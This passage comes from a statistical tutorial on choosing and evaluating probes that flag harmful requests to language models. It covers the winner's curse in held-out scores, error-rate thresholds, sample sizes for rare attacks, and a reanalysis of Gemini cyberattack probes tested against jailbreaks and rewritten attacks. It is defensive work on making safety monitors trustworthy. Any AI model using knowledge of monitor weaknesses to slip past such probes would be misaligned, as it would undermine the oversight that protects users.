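The problem is worse for miss rates because harmful examples are scarce. Suppose each of the 200 candidates misses 10% of harmful conversations, and the team picks the one that misses the fewest of its 100 harmful conversations. That candidate will miss 2.8 of the 100 on average, so its miss rate will appear to be about 3% when it is really 10%.

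### Two unequal candidates

Now suppose there are only two candidates, with true error rates of 4% and 5%. The difference between their scores averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.95}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.66 \text{ points}.$$

The worse candidate wins if this difference falls more than 1.53 standard deviations below its average, which happens in about 6% of datasets. Each such mistake adds 1 point of regret, so the expected regret is 0.06 points. In the normal approximation, the expected optimism for a true gap of $\Delta$ is $s\,\varphi(\Delta/s)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Here that is 0.08 points, and subtracting the expected regret leaves 0.02 for the margin.

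The optimism is much larger when the worse candidate is selected. If the 4% candidate wins, its score is too low by about 0.04 percentage points on average. If the 5% candidate wins, its score averages about 4.3%, which is 0.7 points too low. The team sees only the score, so it cannot tell whether it selected the better candidate.

The size of the gap affects regret and optimism differently. In the table, the worse candidate always has an error rate of 5%, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

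| Error rate of the better candidate | Chance that the worse one wins | Expected regret | Expected margin | Expected optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (equal) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4.5% | 23% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3% | 0.06% | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.001 |

Regret is low at both ends of the table. When the candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, and when they differ greatly, the wrong one is almost never chosen. Optimism is highest when the candidates are equal and falls steadily as the gap between them widens. A team whose candidates are all about equally good therefore risks the least by choosing the wrong one, but the score it reports is likely to be overstated the most.

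### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Real candidates rarely make independent mistakes. Suppose the 200 candidates with a 5% error rate have mistakes with a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ between any two of them. On about 19 of the 2,000 conversations, one of the two is then right and the other wrong. In the normal approximation, the error in candidate $k$'s score is

$$\hat R(\psi_k) - R(\psi_k) \approx \sigma_n\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_k\big),$$

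where $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of one score (0.49 points here), $Z_0$ is noise that all candidates share, and $Z_k$ is noise of the candidate's own. The shared noise moves every score by the same amount, so it has no influence on who wins, and it averages to zero. Selection can exploit only the candidates' own noise. The expected optimism therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-0.9} \approx 0.32$, from 1.3 points to about 0.4, and the winner shows an error rate of about 4.6%.

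The shared noise remains, however. Its standard deviation is 0.46 points, so on a single dataset it can distort the winner's score more than selection does.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar real classifiers are by comparing 66 models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. With an average error rate of 24.4%, this implies a correlation of about 0.6, enough to reduce the expected optimism by a little over a third. Much of the similarity came from images that were easy or hard for all the models. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

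Classifiers that rarely make mistakes can agree on most inputs even when their mistakes are not highly correlated. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 network designs from an automated search. Pairs of these agreed in this sense on 97.5% of images on average. But their average accuracy was 96.8%, so they would have agreed on almost 94% even if their mistakes were independent, and the correlation is again only about 0.6. A team with such accurate classifiers should therefore calculate the correlation of their mistakes instead of relying on the agreement rate.

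Mania and colleagues also proved a bound for candidates fixed in advance that accounts for their similarity. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard argument allows 257,397 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. This is a modest gain in accuracy because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The guarantee also has to cover the noise that the models share, which does not affect the average optimism.

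Similarity also makes the choice more reliable. If the mistakes of the 4% and 5% candidates have a correlation of 0.6, the worse one wins in less than 1% of datasets instead of 6%. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (2019) describes an extreme case for models that predict a number and are scored by squared error. The largest part of the error in a cross-validated score is then the same for every model. With enough data, cross-validation reliably picks the more accurate of two models but is uninformative about the test error of either one. An analyst would estimate that error better from the noise in the outcomes alone.

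More data does not always make the right choice more likely. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) compares the best parametric model (one with a fixed number of parameters) with a model that overfits slightly. Both have estimation errors of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the difference between them shrinks as the data grows, and the chance of picking the wrong one does not go to zero. The regret still goes to zero, because the wrong model's performance approaches that of the best one.

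### A ceiling on the optimism

The maximal inequality behind the oracle bound also limits the winner's expected optimism. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$0 \le E\big[R(\psi_{\hat k}) - \hat R(\psi_{\hat k})\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}.$$

For 200 candidates and 2,000 conversations, the ceiling is 3.6 points, while the optimism of the equal, independent candidates was 1.3 points. Most of the gap arises because the inequality must hold even for losses with a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for a loss between 0 and 1. With an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is only 0.22, and using that value lowers the ceiling to 1.6 points.

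Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derive a more general version. If each loss is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\big|E[\text{optimism}]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I}{n}}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the scores and the selected candidate, which measures how strongly the choice depends on noise in the scores. A team that picks its classifier without looking at the held-out data has $I = 0$ and no bias. If the team always picks the candidate with the best score, $I$ is the entropy of the winner's identity, which measures how unpredictable the winner is from one dataset to the next. This entropy reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all candidates are equally likely to win, and with $\sigma = 1/2$ the bound then equals the ceiling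 above. Russo and Zou note that the bound is nearly exact for many candidates with independent normal scores and equal means.

When one candidate is clearly better, the winner is easier to predict and the bound is lower. In the example with error rates of 4% and 5%, the worse candidate wins 6% of the time, so the entropy is 0.24 instead of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The bound falls from 1.3 points to 0.8, which is still about ten times the actual optimism of 0.08.

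A team cannot correct its score by adding the ceiling to it. For the 200 equal candidates, this would turn 3.7% into 7.3%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected score. The ceiling is also not a confidence interval, because it limits only an average over datasets. An interval for the winner has to account for both the selection and the ordinary noise in a single score.

### What changes with several folds

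For V-fold cross-validation, let $\bar R(k)$ be the average true risk of the $V$ classifiers that recipe $k$ produces, and let $\hat R_{CV}(k)$ be the recipe's cross-validated risk. Van der Vaart and colleagues define the oracle as the recipe with the lowest $\bar R(k)$ for the given training sets. Because this oracle depends on the data, the error in its score may not average to zero, and the simple identity can fail.

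The remedy is to compare the winner with a fixed recipe $k^*$, the one with the lowest expected $\bar R(k)$ over all possible datasets. For any fixed recipe, the cross-validated risk is right on average, and so

$$E\big[\bar R(\hat k) - \hat R_{CV}(\hat k)\big] = E\big[\bar R(\hat k) - \bar R(k^*)\big] + E\big[\hat R_{CV}(k^*) - \hat R_{CV}(\hat k)\big].$$

The margin on the right still cannot be negative, although the regret term could in principle be negative, because the winner may differ from dataset to dataset and happen to suit each one better than $k^*$ does. Either way, the winner's cross-validated risk is on average no higher than the risk of the best fixed recipe.

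Retraining the winner on all the data usually lowers its true risk a little, which offsets some of the optimism. The ceiling, like the oracle bound, weakens with more folds. With ten folds of 200 conversations, it rises from 3.6 points to 11.5.

### Three quantities behind one name

Researchers use "winner's curse" for more than one quantity. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two of them for randomised experiments in which a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best average outcome. The *selective* winner's curse compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value, and the *global* winner's curse compares it with the true value of the best treatment. On every dataset, the selective curse minus the global curse equals the regret. The table defines both curses in terms of losses instead of outcomes and gives their expected values,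 in percentage points, for two of the examples with independent mistakes.

| Quantity | Definition for a loss | 200 candidates at 5% | Two candidates at 4% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | Winner's true risk minus its held-out risk | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| Global winner's curse | Oracle's true risk minus the winner's held-out risk | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| Regret | Winner's true risk minus the oracle's true risk | 0 | 0.06 |

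The selective curse is the same quantity as the optimism, and the global curse equals the margin on average. The oracle inequality bounds only the regret. A team that reports the miss rate of the classifier it deploys needs to know the selective curse. The global curse matters to anyone who wants to know how good the library's best classifier is, whether or not the team picked it.

The two curses are easy to mix up. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised a simulation of a choice among three alternatives with noisy value estimates. When the true values were two standard deviations of the noise apart, the decision maker picked the best alternative 92% of the time. The winner's true value still fell short of its estimate by 0.21 standard deviations on average, compared with only 0.05 in the original article. Smith and Winkler attribute the discrepancy to an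 error in the simulation model. The difference of 0.16 matches the expected regret, since a wrong choice has an 8% chance and usually loses two standard deviations. The same holds for the other separations in their table, so the original figures were apparently the global curse instead of the selective one.

Berman and colleagues found in their simulations that the best method depends on the goal. To minimise regret, they recommend adopting the treatment with the highest observed average. That average is a good estimate of the treatment's true value only when the treatments differ a lot; otherwise it needs correcting. Corrections can make the estimate more variable, and no correction they tested was best for every purpose.

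### Over-fitting the selection criterion

Selection can also produce a large regret if a team searches very many settings on little data. For *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each, and on each one adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to lower its four-fold cross-validated error. On average, the cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted chance patterns in the sample.

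A richer library can lead to a worse choice. On 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a kernel classifier with one width setting to a version with a separate width for every input feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so its oracle is at least as good. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, while the flexible version did significantly better on only one. On the "heart" dataset, with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but the higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

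This is consistent with the oracle inequality, because the inequality's remainder is large when the library is big and the dataset is small. The selection score was also a form of leave-one-out cross-validation, which the proofs do not cover.

In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot chose settings on validation sets of only 64 examples. The choice normally worked well, but the validation error of the chosen settings was strongly biased. They also measured the bias on the 13 benchmarks by choosing two settings on all the data and then running ten-fold cross-validation with those settings. On every benchmark, this gave a lower error rate than repeating the selection inside each fold, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. On many benchmarks, the gap was as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

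Cawley and Talbot conclude that a score's variance matters at least as much as its bias when the score is used for selection. A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their ranking, but noise can.

### When more data does not help

In all these examples the winner's curse comes from sampling noise, so a larger held-out set reduces it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a version that persists even with unlimited data. It arises when analysts score a decision with a predictive model that is systematically wrong somewhere, instead of observing the decision's results.

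In one example, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose until close to the maximum dose, then drops steeply to zero at the maximum. An analyst fits a single straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose, the line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, so the analyst chooses that dose and expects 99.5% of the peak benefit, when the true benefit is zero. Fitting a second model on separate data does not reveal the mistake, because with unlimited data both fits give the same line.

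Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients to make them more stable, can have the same effect even when the model has the right form. They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 US locations, with employment chances set so that no assignment could beat a random one. Model-based evaluation still gave an estimated employment gain of around 60%.

A team that scores a fixed set of candidates against correct labels does not have this problem, because each candidate's score is right on average. The team may have it if a language model supplies the labels. Suppose the labelling model marks 10 of the 100 harmful conversations as harmless because the requests are in code. Candidate C flags all 100 harmful conversations and nothing else, so the labels give it 10 false alarms and an error rate of 0.5%. Candidate D misses the 10 coded requests, makes no other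 mistakes and gets a perfect score. The team therefore selects D, although D misses 10% of the harmful conversations and C misses none. Adding more conversations labelled by the same model would only make the team more likely to select D.

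## Setting the loss, counting the candidates and sizing the held-out set

Before seeing any scores, a team should write down which mistakes it will penalise, which classifiers it will compare, how many conversations it will label and how it will divide them. The oracle inequality treats all these decisions as fixed. A team that changes its penalties or its split after seeing the scores is in effect trying more candidates than it counted.

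### From error rates to an average loss

Teams usually think in terms of two error rates, while the theorem needs one average loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Classification using Ensemble Learning under Weighted Misclassification Loss*, connect the two for doctors who must decide without a laboratory test whether an HIV treatment has failed. A miss has penalty $\lambda$ and a false alarm $1-\lambda$. If a share $p$ of cases is positive, the average loss is

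$$R_\lambda = \lambda\, p \cdot \text{miss rate} + (1-\lambda)(1-p) \cdot \text{false alarm rate}.$$

Each case contributes one bounded penalty, so the theorem applies. But the weight on each error rate depends on the share of harmful conversations, $p$, as well as on the penalties. If a miss has a penalty of 1, a false alarm has a penalty of 0.2, and 5% of conversations are harmful, the average loss is 0.05 times the miss rate plus 0.19 times the false alarm rate. Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point then increases the average loss as much as raising the miss rate by 3.8 points.

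This can reverse a decision. Under these penalties, candidate A (12% misses, 1% false alarms) had an average loss of 0.79%, compared with 1.05% for candidate B (20% misses, 0.26% false alarms). If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, A's average loss is 0.20% and B's is 0.05%.

A team that wants fixed weights on the two rates, whatever the share of harmful conversations, can divide each weight by the share of its class:

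$$w_m \cdot \text{miss rate} + w_f \cdot \text{false alarm rate} = E\left[\frac{w_m}{p}\,1\{\text{miss}\} + \frac{w_f}{1-p}\,1\{\text{false alarm}\}\right].$$

Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using a weighted sum of this kind. If both weights are one half and 5% of conversations are harmful, each miss has a penalty of 10 and each false alarm a penalty of 0.53. The loss is still bounded, but a few harmful conversations dominate the average.

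The loss used to select a classifier can differ from the loss used to train it. Phillips and colleagues point out that a library can mix candidates trained on different losses, and that models trained on the logarithmic loss sometimes rank cases better than models trained specifically to rank them.

The threshold must be chosen as carefully as the score. With penalties of 1 and 0.2, a threshold of one sixth is best if the score is the true probability of harm, but a probe's output may be a poor estimate of that probability. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of setting an ensemble's threshold. One fits the score first and then picks the threshold on the same data. The other uses cross-validated predictions to choose the ensemble weights and the threshold together, and generally had lower loss on new data.

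### Ranking measures and precision

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. In *AUC-Maximizing Ensembles through Metalearning*, LeDell, van der Laan and Petersen (2016) built ensemble super learners that directly maximise AUC. In tests on twenty datasets, these ensembles often had a higher cross-validated AUC than ensembles fitted in the usual ways.

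The loss behind AUC is computed on pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The team's 100 harmful and 1,900 harmless conversations form 190,000 pairs, but each harmful conversation appears in 1,900 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. To handle this dependence, we can match every harmful conversation with a different harmless one, which gives 100 pairs with no conversation in common. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average over these pairs, and the full AUC is the mean of such averages over all possible matchings. Because the exponential function is convex, Hoeffding's bound also holds for the full AUC, with $n = 100$. For 200 candidates, the expected regret in AUC is then at most $\sqrt{\ln 200/200}$, or 16 points.

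According to the documentation for *auc functions*, a set of R functions, computing AUC separately in each cross-validation fold can be problematic when there are few data or many folds. With 20 folds, each AUC in the example would be based on five harmful conversations.

Selecting by AUC may also pick the wrong classifier, because AUC averages over all thresholds while a deployed system uses one. Suppose probe E scores 90% of harmful conversations above every harmless one and ranks the rest randomly among the harmless ones, for an AUC of 0.95. Probe F scores every harmful conversation above 97% of the harmless ones but below the other 3%, for an AUC of 0.97. If the operator tolerates false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless conversations, E catches 90% of the harmful ones and F catches none.

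In their flowchart, Phillips and colleagues suggest using the area under the precision-recall curve instead when classes are rare. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. It is a ratio of two averages, and its denominator differs between candidates. A candidate that flags only one conversation and happens to be right has a precision of 100%. Precision also depends heavily on how common harm is. A classifier with 10% misses and 1% false alarms has a precision of 83% on the team's data, but under 1% where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

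A minimum precision is easier to handle than precision itself. A classifier has a precision of at least $c$ exactly when

$$E\big[1\{\text{flagged}\}\,(c - Y)\big] \le 0,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side is an average over conversations of a bounded quantity, so the team can test the requirement with the usual inequalities.

### Holding one error rate below a limit

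Many teams want the fewest misses possible while keeping false alarms below a limit, or the reverse. The obvious method sets the threshold so that the measured rate just meets the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%. The true error rate exceeded the limit in about half of them, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

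Their remedy is to set a stricter threshold using examples that played no part in training. Suppose the team wants a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ and sets the threshold so that $m$ of its $n$ harmful conversations get through. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ is then at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The team picks the largest $m$ that keeps this sum below a chosen tolerance, say 5%. With 100 harmful conversations and a limit of 5%, the sum is 3.7% for $m=1$ and 11.8% for $m=2$. The threshold may therefore let through at most one of the 100 harmful conversations, even though five would be 5% of them.

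The held-out set needs a minimum number of harmful conversations even if the threshold catches all of them. With $m = 0$ the sum is $(1-\alpha)^n$, and for a limit of $\alpha = 5\%$ it falls below 5% only when $n$ is at least 59. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this minimum applies only to the examples set aside to choose the threshold. A small training set may produce a poor classifier, but the limit still holds.

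These figures are for one probe. If the team sets thresholds for 200 probes and deploys the one with the fewest false alarms, it will tend to pick a probe whose threshold came out too permissive. The simplest correction is to divide the tolerance by the number of probes.

| Limit on the true error rate | Examples of that class needed for one probe | For the best of 200 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% misses | 59 harmful | 162 harmful |
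| 0.1% false alarms | 2,995 harmless | 8,290 harmless |

The team has too little data for three of the four entries. With 100 harmful conversations and 200 probes, the lowest miss rate it could guarantee this way is 8%.

*HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, extends the method to classes ranked by severity, with a separate limit for each class on how often its members are misclassified as less severe. This would suit a team that grades requests as dangerous, doubtful or harmless.

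*Learn then Test* (2021) offers a more general approach that works for any bounded loss and for settings other than thresholds. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) sets it out in steps:

1. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that its risk is at least $\alpha$.
2. Compute its held-out risk $\hat R$ on $n$ examples and the p-value $e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat R)^2}$, or 1 if $\hat R$ is above $\alpha$.
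3. Correct the p-values for the number of candidates, and keep the candidates whose hypothesis the data reject.

With high probability every remaining candidate meets the limit, so the team can choose among them by any other criterion, such as speed. But this p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is weak for small error rates. Showing that one probe misses under 5% of harmful conversations takes at least 600 of them, even if the probe catches them all, while the exact binomial calculation takes 59. A team that works with misses and false alarms should use the binomial version.

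### What counts as a candidate

Each design choice the team varies multiplies the size of the library. Suppose the team's 200 candidates are two probe designs with 100 seeds each. If it also tries 10 layers of the language model, five training sets and 20 thresholds, it has 200,000 candidates. Each wording of a detection prompt also counts as a candidate, as does each training checkpoint the team scores on the held-out data.

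A classifier counts toward $K$ if its held-out score could have led the team to choose it, even if the team later dropped it and never mentioned it. Classifiers that the team discarded using other data do not count. For example, a team could pick the best seed of each of two designs on one validation set, then compare those two classifiers on another. $K$ is then 2 for the second set, but splitting the data makes each set smaller.

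Counting generously costs little. The table gives the bound from Hoeffding's inequality on the expected regret, $\sqrt{\ln K/(2n)}$, in percentage points.

| Candidates | $n = 100$ | $n = 2{,}000$ | $n = 20{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 20,000 | 22.3 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,000,000 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

A small held-out set is a much more serious problem than a large library. Increasing the number of candidates from 200 to 2 million raises the bound by 65%, while cutting the held-out set from 2,000 conversations to 100 more than quadruples it. The team with 200,000 candidates could bring its bound back to 3.6 points by labelling about 2,600 more conversations.

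Extra thresholds on one probe cost even less, as its largest error does not grow with their number. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality makes this precise:

$$P\left(\max_\tau \big|\text{measured} - \text{true miss rate at } \tau\big| > t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful conversations. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single threshold fixed in advance. A team that bounds misses and false alarms separately can therefore count each probe once.

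The rule of thumb by Phillips and colleagues is much stricter than the theory. For an effective sample size of up to 500, they suggest at most one fifth as many candidates, and above 500, as many as the computer can handle. The team's effective sample size is exactly 500, so the limit is 100 candidates. Replacing one harmless conversation with a harmful one would push the effective sample size above 500 and leave computing capacity as the only limit. The rule is meant for methods that learn from the same small dataset, where very flexible ones tend to do badly. It is less relevant to classifiers already trained on other data.

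### What the bounds give for 200 candidates and 2,000 conversations

The most specialised bound for classification is Corollary 6.2 of van der Vaart and colleagues. With $\gamma = 1$, $D = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, its remainder is

$$1.5 \times \frac{16\ln 201}{2{,}000} \times [1 + 3e] \approx 1.5 \times 0.0424 \times 9.15 \approx 0.58.$$

These are the most favourable values of $\gamma$ and $D$, and they mean that no label is ambiguous, so the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes and excess risk equals the error rate. The corollary then guarantees that the winner's expected error rate is at most twice the oracle's plus a remainder of 58 percentage points. This bound is useless, because a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of 5%. No choice of $\delta$ brings the remainder below 54 points. At $\delta = 0.5$, the team would need about 117,000 conversations to reduce it to one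 point.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound at this sample size because its constants are small. It limits the expected regret to 3.6 points, whatever the candidates are. The single-dataset version limits the regret on the team's own dataset to 9.1 points with 95% probability.

Bernstein's inequality also takes the variance of the loss into account. If no candidate's loss has a variance above $\sigma^2$, the expected regret is at most

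$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln K}{n}} + \frac{\ln K}{3n}.$$

For error rates near 2%, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0196 and the bound is 1.02 + 0.09, or about 1.1 points. The team does not know the true error rates, so it would have to estimate the variances and allow for estimation error. If no candidate has an error rate above 2%, the regret cannot exceed 2 points even without this bound.

| Bound | Extra condition | Value in points | What the team may conclude |
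|---|---|---|---|
| Corollary 6.2 | No ambiguous labels | 58, plus twice the oracle's error rate | Nothing useful |
| Hoeffding, one dataset | None | 9.1 | The regret is at most this with 95% probability |
| Hoeffding, average | None | 3.6 | The expected regret is at most this |
| Bernstein, average | All error rates near 2% | 1.1 | The expected regret is at most this |

The actual regret is usually well below these limits. Suppose the true error rates of the 200 candidates are normally distributed around 5% and the errors in their scores are independent. As with two candidates, the expected regret is greatest at an intermediate spread, which is a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points in the normal approximation. At that spread, the oracle's error rate is about 3.9% and the winner's is 0.4 points higher, so the regret is a ninth of the Hoeffding bound.

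A small regret in the overall error rate can mean many more missed harmful conversations. One point is 20 of the 2,000 conversations, and all 20 could be harmful. With a regret of 1.1 points, the winner could therefore miss 22 more of every 100 harmful conversations than the oracle does.

### When harmful conversations are few

The sample size for the miss rate is the number of harmful conversations. With only 100 of them, the best of 200 independent candidates that each miss 10% appeared to miss 2.8%. With 400 it would appear to miss about 6%, and with 1,000 about 7.5%.

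Having few harmful conversations also makes the choice of candidate unreliable. Suppose one candidate misses 5% of harmful conversations and the other 199 each miss 10%, again independently. The team picks the candidate with the fewest misses among 100 harmful conversations and breaks ties at random. The better candidate usually misses three to seven, but the lowest count among the other 199 is usually two to four. The team therefore picks the better candidate in only about 17% of datasets, and the expected regret is 4.2 percentage points. With 1,000 harmful conversations, the team would pick the better candidate more than 99% of the time.

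Rare false alarms cause a similar problem. If every candidate has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance that a candidate flags none of the 1,900 harmless conversations is $0.999^{1{,}900}$, or 15%, so about 30 of the 200 candidates would tie at zero false alarms. A candidate with twice that false alarm rate would have a 2% chance of also scoring zero. The team therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, such as preferring the fewest misses or the lowest running cost, and should choose it before scoring the candidates.

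Harmless conversations are easy to find because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless. A team can therefore run its candidates on 100,000 unlabelled conversations and treat every flag as a false alarm. This slightly overstates the false alarm rate, but reviewers can check the flagged conversations and remove the harmful ones from the count. A candidate with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 conversations, give or take 10, so the team could tell it apart from one with a rate of 0.2%.

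Harmful conversations cost more to collect, so it helps to know how many are worth having. Suppose the team collects $n_h$ harmful and $n_b$ harmless conversations as separate samples, and gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate weights $w_m$ and $w_f$. The Hoeffding argument then bounds the expected regret by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2}\left(\frac{w_m^2}{n_h} + \frac{w_f^2}{n_b}\right)}.$$

With weights of one half, 100 harmful and 1,900 harmless conversations give a bound of 8.3 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of harmful ones. With 1,000 of each, the bound falls to 3.6 points. For a fixed total, the bound is lowest when the numbers of harmful and harmless conversations are proportional to their weights. False alarm rates are usually close to zero, so they are less noisy than the bound assumes, which is a reason to collect an even larger share of harmful conversations.

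### Keeping related conversations together

Red-teamers, who look for ways around a safety system, often produce harmful examples by rewording one successful attack many times. This causes two problems if the team's 100 harmful conversations are 10 attacks, each worded 10 ways.

Cross-validation may score candidates on near-copies of their training data. If each conversation has ten wordings and the team uses ten random folds, about eight of the other nine wordings will be in the training data when the team scores any one of them. Each attack family (attacks based on the same idea) therefore belongs in a single fold. Where the families are unclear, the team can group conversations by source, such as the author, the red-teaming exercise or the template. A single held-out set needs the same separation from the training data. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, had no prompts in common between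 their training, validation and test data.

The other problem is that there is less information than the count suggests, and grouping does not fix this. If the results for two wordings of the same attack have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ conversations in families of size $m$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 100 harmful conversations are worth about 18. With $\rho = 1$ they are worth 10, and writing further versions of the same attacks adds nothing.

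Phillips and colleagues deal with this by counting independent clusters instead of observations. Ten attack families then give an effective sample size of $5 \times 10 = 50$ instead of 500, and their limit on the library drops from 100 candidates to 10. The effective sample size also determines the number of folds in their flowchart:

| Effective sample size | Number of folds |
|---|---|
| Up to about 30 | One for each observation (leave-one-out) |
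| Up to about 500 | At least 20 |
| Up to about 5,000 | At least 10 |
| Up to about 10,000 | At least 5 |
| Larger | At least 2 |

*Practical considerations for variable screening in the super learner* (2023) applied this advice in simulations with continuous outcomes, using 20 folds for up to 500 observations and 10 for more. If all the team's conversations were independent, the same rule would give 20 folds with five harmful conversations in each. But the flowchart also caps the number of folds at the number of rare cases, so that every fold can include one. With ten attack families, the team can use at most ten folds.

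This advice to use many folds on small datasets conflicts with the oracle bound, which weakens with each added fold. A team that scores finished classifiers avoids the conflict by using all its held-out conversations as a single test set.

When attack families differ in size, the loss depends on whether conversations or families are weighted equally. Suppose one attack accounts for 55 of the 100 harmful conversations and nine others account for five each. A candidate that misses only the large family has a miss rate of 55% if every conversation counts equally, and 10% if every family does. Phillips and colleagues evaluate the loss at the level of the cluster, which corresponds to the 10% figure. Weighting families equally is sensible if the number of versions only reflects how long one red-teamer kept going. If the attack is really that common among users, the 55% figure is closer to the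 risk in deployment. A team worried about attackers who look for the classifier's weakest spot might prefer to use the highest miss rate on any family instead of either average.

Grouping cannot help if the source of a conversation reveals its label. If all the harmful conversations come from red-teaming and all the harmless ones from ordinary users, a probe can score well in every fold by detecting the red-teamers' style. The team also needs harmless conversations from the red-teamers, such as legitimate security questions written in the same style as the attacks.

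## What published probe studies gained and lost by selecting

Judging a selection requires test scores for the rejected candidates as well as the winner. Kramár and colleagues published such scores for probes that detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several other studies from 2026 allow smaller checks.

### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues chose the best of 100 seeds for each probe design by its loss on validation data, which consisted of 8,283 ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and 483 short attack prompts. They made the test data different so that nobody would tune a threshold on the test distribution. The ordinary test prompts were all about coding, and the test data also included kinds of prompts absent from the validation data, such as legitimate security questions, multi-turn attacks, harmless prompts averaging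 more than 900,000 tokens, attacks inserted into similarly long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

The test loss uses the same weights of 50, 5 and 2 as the choice of threshold. The published values match these weights if one first averages the error rates within each type:

$$\text{test loss} = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,M + 2\,F_{\text{security}}}{57}.$$

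Here $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false alarm rate on two sets of ordinary prompts, $M$ is the average miss rate on five sets of attacks, and $F_{\text{security}}$ is the average false alarm rate on two sets of security questions.

The chosen seed's test loss was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than that of the seed with the median validation loss. The median improvement across the ten designs was only 0.3 points. The table shows test losses, in percent, for five of the designs.

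| Probe design | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within sliding windows | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Window attention with 20 heads, scored by maximum | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Linear, moving average | 8.4 | 8.6 | 4.7 |

Most of the average gain came from two designs whose results varied a lot between seeds. For the linear probe with a moving average, the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed. Over all ten designs, selection achieved about a third of the gain that would have come from picking the best seed on the test data.

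### Seeds, designs and training recipes

Kramár and colleagues advise teams to search over designs before seeds. They report that, with median seeds, the best design beats the averaging linear probe by 3.9 points, 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. (The medians in their appendix give 3.7 points.) This comparison overstates the benefit of choosing a design, because it starts from a weak design but a typical seed. Going from a typical design to the best one gains about 1 point, not much more than the average gain of 0.8 from choosing seeds.

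They repeated the experiment on 12 public datasets with the open model Gemma-2 9B. The best design had an AUC 0.109 higher than the linear probe, while picking the best seed on the test data added 0.011 on average. But their training settings suited much larger probes, and their linear probe had a median AUC of only 0.814. A logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear classifier, reached 0.944 on the same datasets, and the best designs reached 0.975. Most of the apparent advantage over linear probes therefore came from the training settings. The linear probes in the Gemini experiment may have had the same problem.

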